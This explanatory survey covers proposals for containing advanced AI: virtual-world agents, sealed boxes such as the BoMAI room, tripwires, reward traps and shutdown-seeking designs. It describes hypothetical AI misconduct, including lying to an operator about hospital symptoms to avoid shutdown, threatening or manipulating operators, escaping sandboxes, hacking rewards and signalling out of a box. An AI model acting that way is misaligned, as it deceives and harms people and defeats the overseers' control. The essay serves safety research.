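One suggested rule is that a toy world is safe only if it takes less information to describe than the toy world and the physical world together. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules, easily passes. A realistic simulated hospital room might fail, because it would contain thousands of facts about human bodies and medicines, and the shortest explanation for all of them might be a universe with people in it.

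Information leaks out of the virtual world whenever people look at the results, but this is harmless if the agent does not want to influence those people. Leaks into the virtual world are more worrying, and hardware faults are one source because the agent could detect them. To catch these faults, a program could compute every part of the world twice and halt if the results differed. If each computation went wrong independently once in a million times, both would go wrong together once in a trillion times. Repetition does not help against a mistake in the program itself, which would affect both computations in the same way.

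In one experiment, an evolutionary algorithm meant to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, instead evolved a radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers. People have cited this as evidence that even a weak system can find leaks that its designers missed. The experiment can also support the case for virtual worlds, because the algorithm tested its circuits on real hardware. In a computer model without those radio signals, the circuits would have had nothing to pick up.

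The kind of agent Armstrong describes also differs greatly from today's language models. It starts with a complete model of a small world and no knowledge of any other. A language model learns from human writing that people build computers and run programs on them. Developers would have to remove that knowledge or create a capable system in some other way.

### What people could learn from such an agent

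Armstrong's most practical example is drug discovery. People give the AI a library of possible drugs and a description of the site on a protein where a drug should bind. The AI lists the drugs most likely to bind there in its model, and chemists test the top 1,000. Armstrong expects that at least one would probably work, or that the failures would show the model was badly wrong.

The model does not have to be very accurate for this to help. Suppose that 100 drugs in a library of a million bind to the site. The model identifies all of them, but wrongly selects 1 per cent of the others, or about 10,000. If the chemists test 1,000 of the selected drugs at random, they can expect to find about ten that work. If they tested 1,000 drugs from the whole library, they would probably find none. Even though 99 per cent of its selections are wrong, the model makes the search about a hundred times as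 productive.

The AI could also help people find faults in their models. If asked to improve a simulated economy, it might set interest rates to minus 1 per cent. Economists would have to work out whether this was a clever policy that governments could imitate or whether the model had handled the situation badly. If the model was at fault, they would correct it and run the AI again. Armstrong notes that studying an AI's strangest solutions is usually unwise, because they may be attempts to exploit people. He considers it safer here because this AI has no interest in the people studying it.

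Engineering could follow a similar cycle. The AI designs a machine for a toy world with physics like ours, people build it, and if it fails, they look for the difference between the two worlds and correct the simulation. But human engineers respect many requirements that nobody writes down, so a virtual-world agent asked for a light, strong chair might design one that nobody could sit on. Supporters reply that many engineering tasks require no more physics than people already know. That answers doubts about the simulation's accuracy, but people would still have to discover the unwritten requirements one failure at a time.

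Repeated correction is also risky. *AI, cure this fake person’s fake cancer!* warns that people who keep changing the setup until they like the result are in effect searching for whatever wins their approval, which could be a convincing but harmful design. Armstrong also advises against using good behaviour in a virtual world as a reason to release the AI into the real one, because the two worlds are too different.

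An agent that knows nothing about the real world cannot do some tasks, such as advising a government on how to stop somebody else from building dangerous AI. It also cannot translate a novel so that a native speaker would enjoy it, unless its designers put a great deal of human language and culture into its world.

### Why realism makes the agent both more useful and more dangerous

If the virtual world closely resembles reality, the AI's solutions are more likely to work in reality, but they are also more likely to have harmful side effects there. Armstrong imagines an AI with the goal of curing flu and detailed models of biology and how diseases spread. It designs a virus that alters people's DNA and makes them almost immune to flu. Researchers test the virus, see that it works and release it. A few years later the virus kills everyone, which also meets the AI's goal because no one is left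 to catch flu.

The AI in this story does not want to harm real people. It finds a plan that satisfies a careless goal, and the researchers carry it out. Confining an AI's goal to a virtual world does not protect against a bad design that people choose to copy. Armstrong suggests including a definition of death in the model and checking whether the solution kills anyone. This would catch the flu virus if the simulation ran for enough years, but it would miss any harm that nobody had thought to define.

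The drug library is safer because the AI only ranks compounds that people have already chosen, and chemists can test each one separately. A newly designed virus can contain far more that its designers do not understand, and one failure could be irreversible.

A design might also contain an agent. Suppose the AI invents a machine with a controller that works out for itself what kind of world it is in. In the toy world, the controller learns the physics and does its job. When people build the machine in the real world, the controller discovers people it can manipulate and computers it can break into. It has no reason to share the original AI's indifference to the real world, so it could be dangerous even if the original AI was not.

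Designers could try to stop the AI from creating agents, detect agents in its designs, or allow only agents that care about nothing outside the toy world. Armstrong prefers to ask the AI whether its solution involves a general intelligence, and to change the room until it answers no. The AI has nothing to gain from a misleading answer if people only ask, whereas making the absence of such an intelligence part of its goal would give it a reason to exploit any gap in their definition. The method still depends on a definition good enough for the AI to recognise what people are worried about.

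An AI that practises manipulating simulated people may produce results that also manipulate whoever reads them, so Armstrong recommends leaving human-like minds out of the virtual world where possible. For the cancer experiment, he suggests an obedient and not very clever patient, whom the AI would not need to manipulate and could not use for complicated tasks. Readers also suggested that an accurate simulation of a cancer patient might be conscious and suffer through each failed treatment. Armstrong admitted he had not yet considered this and said he could find safer examples. A model of how molecules bind to a protein avoids the problem and gives the AI much less information about the outside world.

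## Sealed boxes for agents with no stake in what happens outside

Armstrong's virtual-world agent leaves the real world alone because its goal concerns a virtual one. Boxing instead limits what an agent can do, whatever its goal. The two approaches can support each other, and the most fully developed combination puts a reward maximiser in a sealed room and rewards it only for what happens before the door opens.

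### What a box can do without a suitable goal

In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined ways of controlling an "oracle", an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. An oracle is useful only if people read its answers and act on them, so its owners cannot block those answers without losing the benefit.

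Later work treats boxing as a security problem with many parts. *Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021) quotes a list of seven parts from the 2017 containment guidelines by Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy. The list includes human factors, the trade-off between security and usability, and tripwires, which are alarms that stop a system when it does something suspicious.

Turchin's model has four levels of defence: a design that fails safely, monitoring and limits on self-improvement, isolation from the outside world, and last-resort measures against an AI that has escaped, such as a wireheading device. Turchin thinks that many independent measures could probably hold a human-level AI but might not hold a superintelligence, so their main purpose is to stop the AI from improving itself to that level.

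Monitoring might catch an AI as it turns against its owners. The AI cannot start hiding its thoughts until it has decided to, so that decision may be briefly visible. Turchin warns that it could be visible for only a millisecond, and that the internal workings of most neural networks are hard to read.

Because Turchin expects any box to fail eventually, he recommends using the most capable systems rarely. If each question carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, the chance of avoiding disaster is about 90 per cent after 1,000 questions and 37 per cent after 10,000.

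This arithmetic treats disasters as independent accidents. But an agent that wants to escape can answer 999 questions honestly and make its attempt on the one that gives it the best chance. A suitable goal could remove the agent's reason to look for a chance to escape.

### An agent that shares a room with its operator

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a design called Boxed Myopic AI, or BoMAI. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step.

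The operator can leave at any time by pressing a button. The episode then ends before the door opens, and BoMAI receives a reward of 0 for every remaining step. The next episode starts only when an operator returns and locks the door. BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise only the current episode's reward.

BoMAI can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, and by then it has received all the reward it is designed to maximize. Suppose it earns 0.6 points per step in an episode of 100 steps. If it persuades the operator to leave after step 40 and seize a power station, it loses the 36 points it would have earned in the remaining 60 steps and gains no reward from the power station.

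BoMAI directly addresses the worry about agents that guard their reward, because it values only reward from the current episode. A short horizon might not restrain a fast agent by itself, but the room ensures that nothing BoMAI sets in motion outside can affect its reward before the episode ends, however fast it is. An episode could therefore last for hours.

BoMAI may still have an incentive to seek power inside the room. For instance, it loses reward if the operator leaves early, so it has a reason to keep the operator there. Critics have imagined an operator who describes worrying symptoms and asks whether to go to hospital. An honest "yes" would end the episode, so BoMAI might say "no". One suggested remedy is for the operator to give a single reward for the whole episode, so that BoMAI has no reason to prolong it.

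### What it takes to seal the room

The argument requires a room that prevents both the computer and the operator from sending information out. If the operator could signal to people outside, those people might do something that affected the reward before the episode ended.

Cohen and his co-authors propose a glass box inside two concrete ones, with a near-vacuum between each pair of walls. A Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves, surrounds the outer concrete box. The computer sits in the inner concrete wall, where the operator can see the screen but cannot reach the hardware. The operator types by blocking laser beams that shine through the glass.

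If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole structure with the operator inside. The paper puts the operator's occupational risk well below that of a coal miner or an astronaut. To leave safely, the operator blocks a particular laser, which disarms the explosives, lets air into the gaps and unlocks the doors.

The hardest leak to close is vibration through the glass box's solid support. The proposed support would cancel most of the vibration and mask the rest with random noise. The paper also considers signalling with neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything, but a person's body blocks only about one every few years.

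Cohen and colleagues believe that a large company or a nation could afford such a room. They don't solve how to engineer the support, and they assume that information can travel only through matter, light, vibration and gravitational waves.

### How BoMAI learns and plans

BoMAI starts with a huge collection of world-models, each of which predicts what BoMAI will observe and how much reward it will get after any sequence of actions. It gives each model a prior probability and updates these probabilities with experience. At the start of an episode, it picks the most probable model and follows the plan that model predicts will earn the most reward.

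AIXI, by contrast, averages the predictions of all its models. If three models had probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, AIXI would use all three, while BoMAI would use only the first. This makes BoMAI's safety easier to analyse, because it is enough to show that the one model it plans with is harmless. An average would always include some models in which outside events affect the reward.

An agent that only followed its best plan might never learn about better ones. BoMAI therefore hands some episodes over to a human mentor, a different person from the operator, who chooses every action. The probability of this is

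p = min(1, η · IG),

where IG is the information BoMAI expects to gain from the episode and η is a constant that the designer chooses. BoMAI learns both about the world and about how the mentor behaves. The arrangement also avoids the danger of an AI exploring on its own, since it might try something disastrous to see what happens.

BoMAI consults the mentor less and less. Theorem 1 shows that if p is the probability that the mentor takes over an episode, the expected sum of p² over all episodes is finite. This is because BoMAI begins with a finite amount of uncertainty and so can gain only a finite amount of information. If p were 1/i in episode i, for example, the mentor would take over an average of only about 14 times in the first million episodes.

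### The human-level result

Theorem 4 states that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would. In symbols,

lim inf (V_BoMAI − V_mentor) ≥ 0, with probability 1,

where V is the expected reward for an episode. BoMAI may sometimes do worse than the mentor by some fixed margin, but it can do so only finitely often, however small the margin.

The proof relies on two earlier theorems, which show that BoMAI's chosen model becomes accurate about the results of both the mentor's behaviour and BoMAI's own. Suppose the model predicts the total reward from each to within 0.01 points. BoMAI picks the plan with the highest predicted reward, so its plan's predicted reward is at least as high as the mentor's. Since each prediction can be off by 0.01, BoMAI's plan can earn at most 0.02 points less than the mentor's. This possible shortfall shrinks towards zero as the errors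 do.

The result holds for any task the operator chooses to reward. Cohen and his co-authors expect BoMAI to go far beyond human level, because it would learn everything it could from its observations. They think it could propose groundbreaking cancer research if the operator supplied enough data, even if its mentor knew little about the subject. The theorem does not establish this, and its only measure of success is the reward the operator gives.

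It also assumes that BoMAI's models include the true world and that the mentor's way of choosing actions is among those BoMAI considers. To meet that assumption, BoMAI needs something like the set of all computable worlds, which no real computer could search.

### Why accurate beliefs are not enough

Because of the room, BoMAI gains nothing by affecting the outside world, but it must also believe this. It has to learn how its reward works, and an accurate record of the past may not be enough to determine this.

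After the operator enters a reward, the computer stores it in memory. BoMAI might take its reward to be either the number the operator enters or the number in the memory cell. The two have matched in every episode so far, so both explanations fit all the evidence. But if the reward is the number in the cell, BoMAI might get more by tricking the operator into starting a process that later changes the cell. It would then have a reason to influence the outside world, even though it cares only about the reward for the current episode.

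The agent in Cohen's magic-box example faced a similar ambiguity but could settle it with an easy test. BoMAI may have no such test, so its initial assumptions have to favour the harmless explanation.

Cohen and colleagues arrange this by limiting memory. They represent each world-model as a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. Between episodes, the machine can use unlimited memory. During an episode, it has only ℓ memory cells, and its prior probability is proportional to

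β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1.

A model can only output rewards during an episode. For an outside event to change one of those rewards, the model has to compute that event in its limited memory. A harmless model can treat the outside world as frozen until the episode ends, then use the unlimited memory to compute what happened there.

Suppose the memory-cell explanation needs 30 more cells than the harmless one. If β is 0.5, its prior is lower by a factor of 2³⁰, or about a billion. No evidence can narrow that gap as long as the two explanations make the same predictions about what actually happens. A real fault that changed a stored reward could begin to narrow it, because the memory-cell explanation would then have predicted something that the harmless one had not. The theorem assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer.

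### The safety theorem and its assumption

In the paper, a world-model is "benign" if the reward it predicts matches some feature of the real world that BoMAI's actions in the current episode cannot affect through events outside the box. An agent that plans with a benign model has no reason to pursue goals outside the box.

Theorem 5 states that

lim(β → 0) P(BoMAI eventually uses only benign models) = 1.

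For any probability below 1, a severe enough penalty on memory makes BoMAI settle on benign models with at least that probability.

The proof combines three statements. BoMAI's chosen model eventually becomes very accurate. With a severe enough penalty, the model also eventually uses no more memory during an episode than a perfectly accurate model would. The third is an assumption that any highly accurate model that is not benign must use more memory than the perfect one. If all three hold, BoMAI cannot keep choosing models that are not benign.

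The argument therefore depends mostly on this assumption. The intuition is that modelling the room and the outside world takes more memory than modelling the room alone. As a preliminary check, Cohen and his co-authors looked at a public leaderboard of agents for simple control tasks. For each task, they found the smallest neural network with an above-average score and used the width of its widest hidden layer as a rough measure of memory. The table shows seven of the ten tasks.

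| Task | Numbers that describe the task's state | Width of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain car (continuous) | 2 | 20 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8 |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 24 |
| Lunar lander | 8 | 64 |
| Ant | 11 | 110 |
| Two-legged walker | 24 | 400 |
| Two-legged walker, harder version | 24 | 1,600 |

Larger tasks generally needed wider networks, but this is weak support for the assumption. The two walkers have states of the same size, yet one network is four times as wide as the other, so difficulty matters as well as size. The networks also had to choose good actions, not predict everything that happens. A closer test would compare one environment with a larger one that contains it, but Cohen and his co-authors found no such data. They present the leaderboard results only as a sign that researchers could test the assumption.

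### What changed in the later version

The 2019 paper left part of the prior unspecified. It counted the cells on a machine's memory tape but not the machine's internal states, which can also hold information. A model might therefore have avoided the penalty by representing the outside world in those states.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, closed this gap by measuring memory as

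ℓ + log₂ S,

where S is the number of internal states. Doubling the number of states now counts as one more memory cell, so a machine with 1,024 times as many states pays for ten extra cells. The paper also proves that the full prior has finite entropy, meaning a finite amount of initial uncertainty, which the earlier paper had only required.

The safety assumption stayed the same, but the later paper notes that some models might not represent anything recognisable in the real world. Such models do not count as benign, so the assumption has to rule them out too. The intuition about room and world helps less with these models because they may not describe the outside world.

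### Before the guarantee takes effect

The guarantee applies only in the long run, and nobody would know when BoMAI had reached that point. A harsher penalty on memory makes the final outcome more reliable but can slow learning. If an accurate model of the room needs 1,000 more cells than a crude one, the evidence has to favour the accurate model by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ before BoMAI will use it when β is 0.5. The factor rises to about 2⁹⁹⁶⁶ when β is 0.001, which is a harsher penalty.

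Cohen and his co-authors suspect that BoMAI would be safe much earlier. It would quickly learn from experience that it earns no more reward once the door opens, and the mentor could demonstrate this repeatedly. BoMAI never sees the outside world directly, so it would probably learn this long before it knew enough to make elaborate plans there.

This argument depends on the order in which BoMAI learns things. A language model trained on human writing would already know a great deal about the outside world when it entered the room, so developers could not rely on it learning about the door first.

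Critics of an early version of the design also worried about models that contain a planner of their own. Such a model could predict accurately for a long time to get BoMAI to rely on it, and then make a false prediction that led BoMAI to do something harmful. Each false prediction would make the model less probable, so it could not do this forever. But this guarantee only covers the long run, so it would not help much if a single harmful episode did unacceptable damage.

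BoMAI's designers also call it "wildly intractable". They hope it will guide practical designs, as the minimax method for choosing moves in a game preceded the Go and chess program AlphaZero. This hope is reasonable for the room and the reward rule, which engineers could copy today. The memory penalty is harder to apply to today's neural networks, which do not choose from an explicit list of world-models. Training a network on short episodes also does not ensure that it optimizes only for reward in the current one.

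### What the operator hears and takes outside

The room protects everyone except the operator, who reads text from a reward-seeking agent throughout the episode. BoMAI has an incentive to give answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. The operator's presence does not make the system safer, so designers could use a program instead for tasks that a program can score. Tasks such as judging an argument or a research plan still need a person.

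BoMAI could also threaten the operator with a disaster outside unless it receives a high reward, and it would have no interest in calling the disaster off. Cohen and his co-authors doubt that such a threat would be credible, because BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who could prevent the disaster by leaving the room and doing nothing.

That reply works for an operator who recognises the threat and can still think clearly. It works less well if BoMAI has persuaded the operator of something false that seems to require action. BoMAI would not be trying to cause harm outside, so a catastrophe is much less likely than if it were. But it would also have no reason to avoid harm, and an idea that earns it high rewards in the room might spread widely once the operator leaves.

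People face a similar problem when they use BoMAI's answers, and Armstrong's flu virus posed the same danger. If BoMAI proposes a drug, the operator rewards it based on how good the proposal looks during the episode, so side effects that appear a year later cannot change the reward.

Cohen and his co-authors recommend learning from failures. If a proposal proves wrong, a better-informed team can return with a new one and ask BoMAI for the strongest argument against it. They argue that such failures are acceptable because a deceptive answer from an agent with no goals outside its box is not in itself dangerous. However, BoMAI's criticism is also designed to convince, so the team may need a reply to the criticism and then a reply to that. If each answer had three plausible replies, the team could have to follow 243 lines of argument to check five rounds.

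The 2021 paper offers two variants meant to produce answers that are correct as well as convincing. In one, two agents in the room debate a yes-or-no question. One is rewarded if the operator decides "yes" and the other if the operator decides "no", and both lose if the door opens early. This prevents either agent from trying to win by gaining power outside, but it still relies on the operator being harder to fool when an equally capable opponent points out mistakes.

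The other variant replaces reward with a test of what the operator has learned. At the end of the episode, the operator reads a description of a possible event and enters the probability c that it will happen. BoMAI aims to maximise the expected value of

log c if the event happens, and log(1 − c) if it does not.

Suppose BoMAI correctly believes an event is 90 per cent likely. Its expected score, in natural logarithms, is −0.69 if the operator says 50 per cent, −0.47 for 99 per cent and −0.33 for 90 per cent. It therefore does best when the operator is accurate, and gains nothing from making the operator overconfident.

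BoMAI predicts the outcomes of events from a log of past results. It treats future log entries as independent of its actions, so it has no reason to rig them. Cohen and colleagues note that this version still needs the sealed room, because otherwise the agent might try to gain power and replace the operator with something better at prediction.

### An agent that stops caring at a set time

Armstrong's time-limited agent, from *Simpler, cruder, virtual world AIs*, relies on a cutoff time T instead of BoMAI's door. People confine the agent until T, then switch it off before reading its output. The agent cares only about what happens before T, so it gains nothing from influencing its readers.

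To enforce this, Armstrong considers an event E that erases the output before anyone reads it. The designer multiplies the agent's utility u by I, which is 1 if E happens and 0 if it does not, so that the agent's expected utility is

P(E) · (expected u, given E).

Even if the chance of erasure is only 1 per cent, the agent's score depends entirely on the cases in which its work is erased before anyone sees it, so a message that would manipulate readers cannot raise that score.

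People must not watch this agent while it works, because if they might intervene before T, the agent has a reason to influence them. BoMAI's operator can watch and reply throughout the episode because the sealed room keeps the effects inside until the episode ends.

The time limit also has to be exact, because even a tiny interest in what happens after T is enough to decide between answers that are otherwise equal. Suppose the agent can produce two answers, each worth 100 points before T, and one of them would manipulate its readers and bring about something worth 1 point after T. If the agent gives events after T a weight of 0.001, the manipulative answer is worth 100.001 points, and the agent chooses it.

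Armstrong suggests making manipulation lower the agent's score. If the manipulative answer lost the agent 0.01 points before T, it would no longer be worth choosing. Shorter outputs would also help. So would erasing the record of the agent's work, though people might have wanted to study it.

BoMAI would have the same weakness if it cared slightly about later episodes. By definition it doesn't, and it breaks ties between equally good plans arbitrarily. A system that developers trained to approximate BoMAI would not be guaranteed to have either property.

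### Agents that have never heard of an outside

*Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (Cannell, 2022) also proposes keeping AIs in an enclosed virtual world, a "simbox", but to test whether a type of AI is both capable and altruistic. Agents grow up in the simbox, gain great powers and then either save their world or destroy it. Developers could release designs that pass the test.

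These worlds would have magic instead of advanced technology, giving agents a difficult system to master and dangerous powers to use well or badly. The agents would lack even the concepts of computation and simulation, so Cannell thinks they would be far less able than people to work out that their world is simulated. Cannell compares them to a genius such as John von Neumann growing up in a village in 400 BC, who at best might have become a Plato. Little or no information would leave the simulation, perhaps only a test score.

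The simbox relies on agents not knowing they are in a simulation, and it does not restrict what they want. An agent that wanted power everywhere would have a reason to escape if it learned that an outside world existed. Cannell acknowledges this limitation and advises against using a simbox for a moderately superhuman AI that knows it is in a simulation, because the AI might be hard to contain and its knowledge would spoil the test.

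Religion could also spoil the test. An agent that expected a judge to reward good behaviour after death would have a selfish reason to act kindly, so developers could not tell whether it was altruistic. Cannell therefore wants worlds whose religions either include no such judgement or base it on rules unrelated to kindness.

Critics reply that an advanced AI might guess, without being taught the idea, that its world is a computation. Such a guess could undermine the simbox but would not by itself undermine BoMAI. Cohen and his co-authors expect a sufficiently advanced BoMAI to infer that an outside world exists, and they argue that it would be safe even if it knew everything about that world.

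## Easy rewards meant to stop an agent that becomes dangerous

A sealed room has to contain an agent no matter how capable it becomes, and Turchin expects every such barrier to fail eventually. To prepare for that failure, some proposals include a large reward that only a dangerously capable agent could reach, in the hope that the agent will take it and stop.

### The Lebowski theorem

The best-known statement of this hope is Joscha Bach's "Lebowski theorem", that no superintelligent AI will bother with a task harder than hacking its own reward. *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence* presents it as an answer to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined an AI that turns the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. Bach's AI would foresee the work involved and change itself to stop caring about paperclips. Stanisław Lem described a similar idea in a 1971 novel,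 where a clever enough machine compares doing a task with getting out of it and picks whichever is easier.

Despite its name, the theorem is a conjecture, and it makes several assumptions. The AI must count a hacked reward as success, which a reward maximiser does but an agent with firm goals about the world does not. It must know of a way to hack the reward. It must also want to avoid effort, whereas an ordinary maximiser cares about difficulty only when it takes more time or lowers the chance of success. Finally, the hacked reward must leave the AI with nothing more to gain, but an agent with a long horizon could still gain by protecting that reward.

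The usual counterexample to the conjecture is Omohundro's chess program, which refuses to edit its count of wins. Defenders of the conjecture find this example inconsistent, because programmers who can convey the true meaning of winning so reliably should also be able to convey what it means to do no harm. But preventing harm leaves less room for error. A program can ignore its counter as long as it has some firm goal about chess, even one that its programmers got slightly wrong, whereas a safeguard has to cover every case that matters because a single gap may be enough for a catastrophe.

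In a modified version of the idea, an AI will take the easiest shortcut that it does not recognise as hacking. For example, a paperclip maximiser might conclude that an infinite universe already contains infinitely many paperclips, and stop. This version could apply to agents with goals about the world, but designers could not choose which shortcut the agent found, and some shortcuts would be harmful.

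### An accidental safety valve

According to an argument made in 2019, hackable rewards may already offer mild protection, because an unsafe AI is more likely to tamper with its reward than to find remote and more harmful ways of increasing it. Superintelligence would also take a lot of training, and a system that learned to hack its reward partway through would have no use for greater intelligence.

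If that is right, partial progress in safety research could increase the danger. Suppose a system could hack its reward in ten ways, which require skill levels from 1 to 10, and could take over the world at level 8. If developers leave all ten open, the system stops improving at level 1. If they close the easiest eight, it stops at level 9, when it is already dangerous. If they close all ten, it never hacks its reward, and safety depends on its goals. The proposer was fairly confident that tampering would come first, but much less confident that partial progress was dangerous.

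The main objection is that developers want working products. A system that hacks its reward does nothing useful, so they will look for the loophole and close it whether or not safety researchers help. Even if a system disables itself completely, its developers still have almost everything they need to build another, and one critic expected a second attempt within weeks. An agent that has hacked its reward may also try to protect that reward.

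Experience so far supports the reply about developers. Small models, such as those in the boat race, have become stuck on false rewards, but developers' most advanced models have become far more capable while continuing to cheat. The argument still gives developers a reason to ask, before they fix one exploitable flaw, how capable a system would have to be to find the next.

### Rewards set as traps

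Turchin suggests deliberately leaving an AI's reward function exposed in its source code as a trap. He expects that an AI that gained access to the code to improve itself would set its reward to the maximum and then stop. The trap would not work on an AI that became dangerous without accessing its own code.

Turchin also describes the opposite arrangement, in which designers lock the reward function in a cryptographically protected box but keep a secret string of numbers that produces the maximum reward. People could leave the string where an escaped AI would find it. The AI would have no reason to resist and might even help. But an AI that knew such strings existed might become obsessed with finding them. Armstrong objected, in a message that Turchin quotes, that the AI might create other agents to protect it while it enjoyed the reward, or behave badly enough to force people to activate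 the mechanism. Turchin finds strings that produce an infinite penalty more promising, because people could place them around an area to keep an AI out.

A trap proposed in 2022 would give an AI an enormous reward for writing an insult in ten-metre letters on Mount Everest. A system that could not affect the physical world, such as a chatbot, could not earn the reward. An AI with advanced nanotechnology could earn it easily and would then have little reason to bother with humanity. The proposer called the idea half-baked and pointed out that the AI might spend all its time on hopeless attempts to reach the mountain.

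One response was to make the reward infinite and let the AI alter its clock, so that it would believe infinite time had already passed. But an infinite reward makes the problem of hopeless attempts worse, because even a one-in-a-billion chance of getting it has infinite expected value, which no finite reward for ordinary work could match.

In a 2026 proposal for using wireheading as containment, the agent would draw all its future reward into the present and stop representing future states. It could then no longer plan a series of steps, and it would have no concept of a future self to protect.

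Current hardware offers nothing of the kind, a limitation acknowledged in the original argument. A computer has a clock but no sense of time to collapse. Corrupting the clock would crash the machine. Slowing the agent's sense of time would not help either, because if each tick felt like a thousand years, the agent would have even more reason to ensure that the next one comes.

The author also proposes testing the agent by sending it a series of inputs. If it stopped responding, people would know that it could no longer process events in order. The author thinks a dangerous agent could not fake this, because faking it requires that ability. But an agent that was still planning could stay silent. The author mentions and rejects making the agent discount the future more steeply, but that option is more practical because it would not require new hardware.

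### The order of difficulty that a trap needs

A trap works only if ordinary tasks are the easiest way for the agent to get what it wants, the trap is harder, and taking over is hardest. Slime Mold Time Mold's *A Stupid Idea for AI Alignment* (2026) gives this order for an AI that wants to die. The AI should find its task easier than killing itself, and killing itself easier than killing people. The blog calls this "Meeseeks alignment", after creatures in the cartoon *Rick and Morty* that exist to complete one task and then vanish. When some of them get a task that is too difficult, they decide it would be easier to kill the man who set it.

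An invented example shows what happens when the order is wrong. Ordinary work earns an agent 1 point, while the trap and a takeover are each worth 10 points if they succeed and nothing if they fail. The agent therefore prefers the trap to its work when its chance of reaching the trap is above 10 per cent. The table shows each system's chance of reaching three different traps, and what it would choose.

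| System | Easy trap | Moderate trap | Hard trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (no chance of takeover) | 50%: takes the trap | 1%: works | 0%: works |
| Useful (0.1% chance of takeover) | 90%: takes the trap | 5%: works | 0.1%: works |
| Dangerous (50% chance of takeover) | 99%: takes the trap | 90%: takes the trap | 5%: tries to take over |

With the easy trap, the system is safe but does no work. The hard trap is never triggered, because a takeover becomes the better option first. Only the moderate trap lets the useful system work and stops the dangerous one.

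Making the trap more rewarding does not solve the problem. If the reward were 1,000 points, the dangerous system would choose even the hard trap, but the useful system would abandon its work for a 5 per cent chance at the moderate one. The moderate trap can also fail if taking over would make the reward last longer. If that made a takeover worth 30 points, the dangerous system would expect 15 points from trying it and only 9 from the trap.

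Metoyer's puzzle is a small experimental parallel in which agents could press a button to reset their artificial needs. Metoyer varied the penalty for each press and trained 20 agents at each level.

| Cost per press | Agents that solved the puzzle | Agents that averaged at least one press per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 19 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 7 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 |

With a penalty of 0.01, the best policy in a simplified version of the puzzle was to press once and then reach the goal, but most trained agents kept pressing and never learned the task. A trap that would hardly distract an ideal agent might therefore ruin the training of a real one. The experiment does not show whether a trap can catch only the more capable agents, because every agent could press the button equally easily.

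It may be impossible to set a reward that stops dangerous agents without also stopping useful ones. Eric Zhang's *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire* (2023) proposes an AI that is allowed to shut itself down once it solves a set problem. Zhang worries that every such problem may be either so easy that any useful AI could solve it or so hard that only an AI already out of control could. Abilities also develop unevenly, so an AI might learn to manipulate people long before it could break a code. Zhang suggests setting several problems that test different abilities, including one that an AI would notice only if it understood its own situation.

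### An AI that wants to shut down

The most developed proposal related to these traps uses shutdown as the reward. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) treats death as a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. It proves that an agent like AIXI that already knows its environment will seek death if its rewards lie between −1 and 0. For example, a life of 100 steps with an average reward of 0.5 is worth 50 points, so the agent prefers it to death. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, the same life is worth −50 points and the agent prefers death.

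Goldstein and the philosopher Pamela Robinson propose AIs whose only final goal is to shut down. Each AI would operate in an "unfriendly environment" that keeps it from shutting down until it develops a dangerous ability. Developers worried about hacking, for instance, could put the off switch in a safe with a cryptographic lock. An AI that could not open the lock would work for people in exchange for access to the switch, while one that learned to hack would open the safe and turn itself off. Similarly, developers could put the shutdown instructions for an offline AI on a website, so that it would shut down if it gained internet access.

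Goldstein and Robinson claim three safety benefits:

- Shutdown is easier to define and reward than a goal such as human flourishing. Developers could define it as computing use below some threshold, and reward an AI in training whenever it pressed an off switch.
- The AI has less reason to take extreme measures to make sure that it has succeeded. An AI that wants at least a thousand paperclips can keep counting them and making spares, but one that has shut down cannot do anything more. It also cannot wrongly believe that it has shut down.
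- The goal acts as a tripwire for dangerous abilities, and one that the AI itself would want to set off.

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops the design further by placing the AI inside two nested sandboxes, with the off switch between them. The inner sandbox is weak, so that any worrying ability is enough to escape it, while the outer one is as strong as possible. If the AI cannot reach the switch, it pursues its secondary goal of helping people. Conitzer expects an AI that makes good decisions to try briefly to escape the inner sandbox and then get on with its work, although Metoyer's agents show that trained systems do not always choose so well.

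Conitzer also sketches a proof that developers using this design would never create a dangerous AI. It requires four things to hold for every dangerous set of abilities:

1. Some weaker set of abilities is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
2. Developers test an AI with abilities between the two before they try anything stronger.
3. That AI escapes and presses the switch immediately.
4. The developers then stop building stronger AIs.

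Conitzer calls these assumptions strong and presents the proof as a way to expose what could go wrong. The last assumption may be the hardest to meet, because a company whose product keeps switching itself off will want to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again, just as developers would close an accidental safety valve. The design can also fail if people come to depend on an AI that has never managed to shut down, and then lose it when it finally finds a way. Conitzer therefore prefers puzzles that an AI either solves at once or never solves.

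### Objections to shutdown-seeking AI

A shutdown-seeking AI might try to make people switch it off. Readers who commented on a 2023 draft by Goldstein and Robinson pointed out that the quickest way might be to do something terrible. An AI that threatens people to get money for a staple factory risks being shut down, which would prevent it from making staples. A shutdown-seeking AI doesn't face that risk when it threatens people, because being shut down is its goal.

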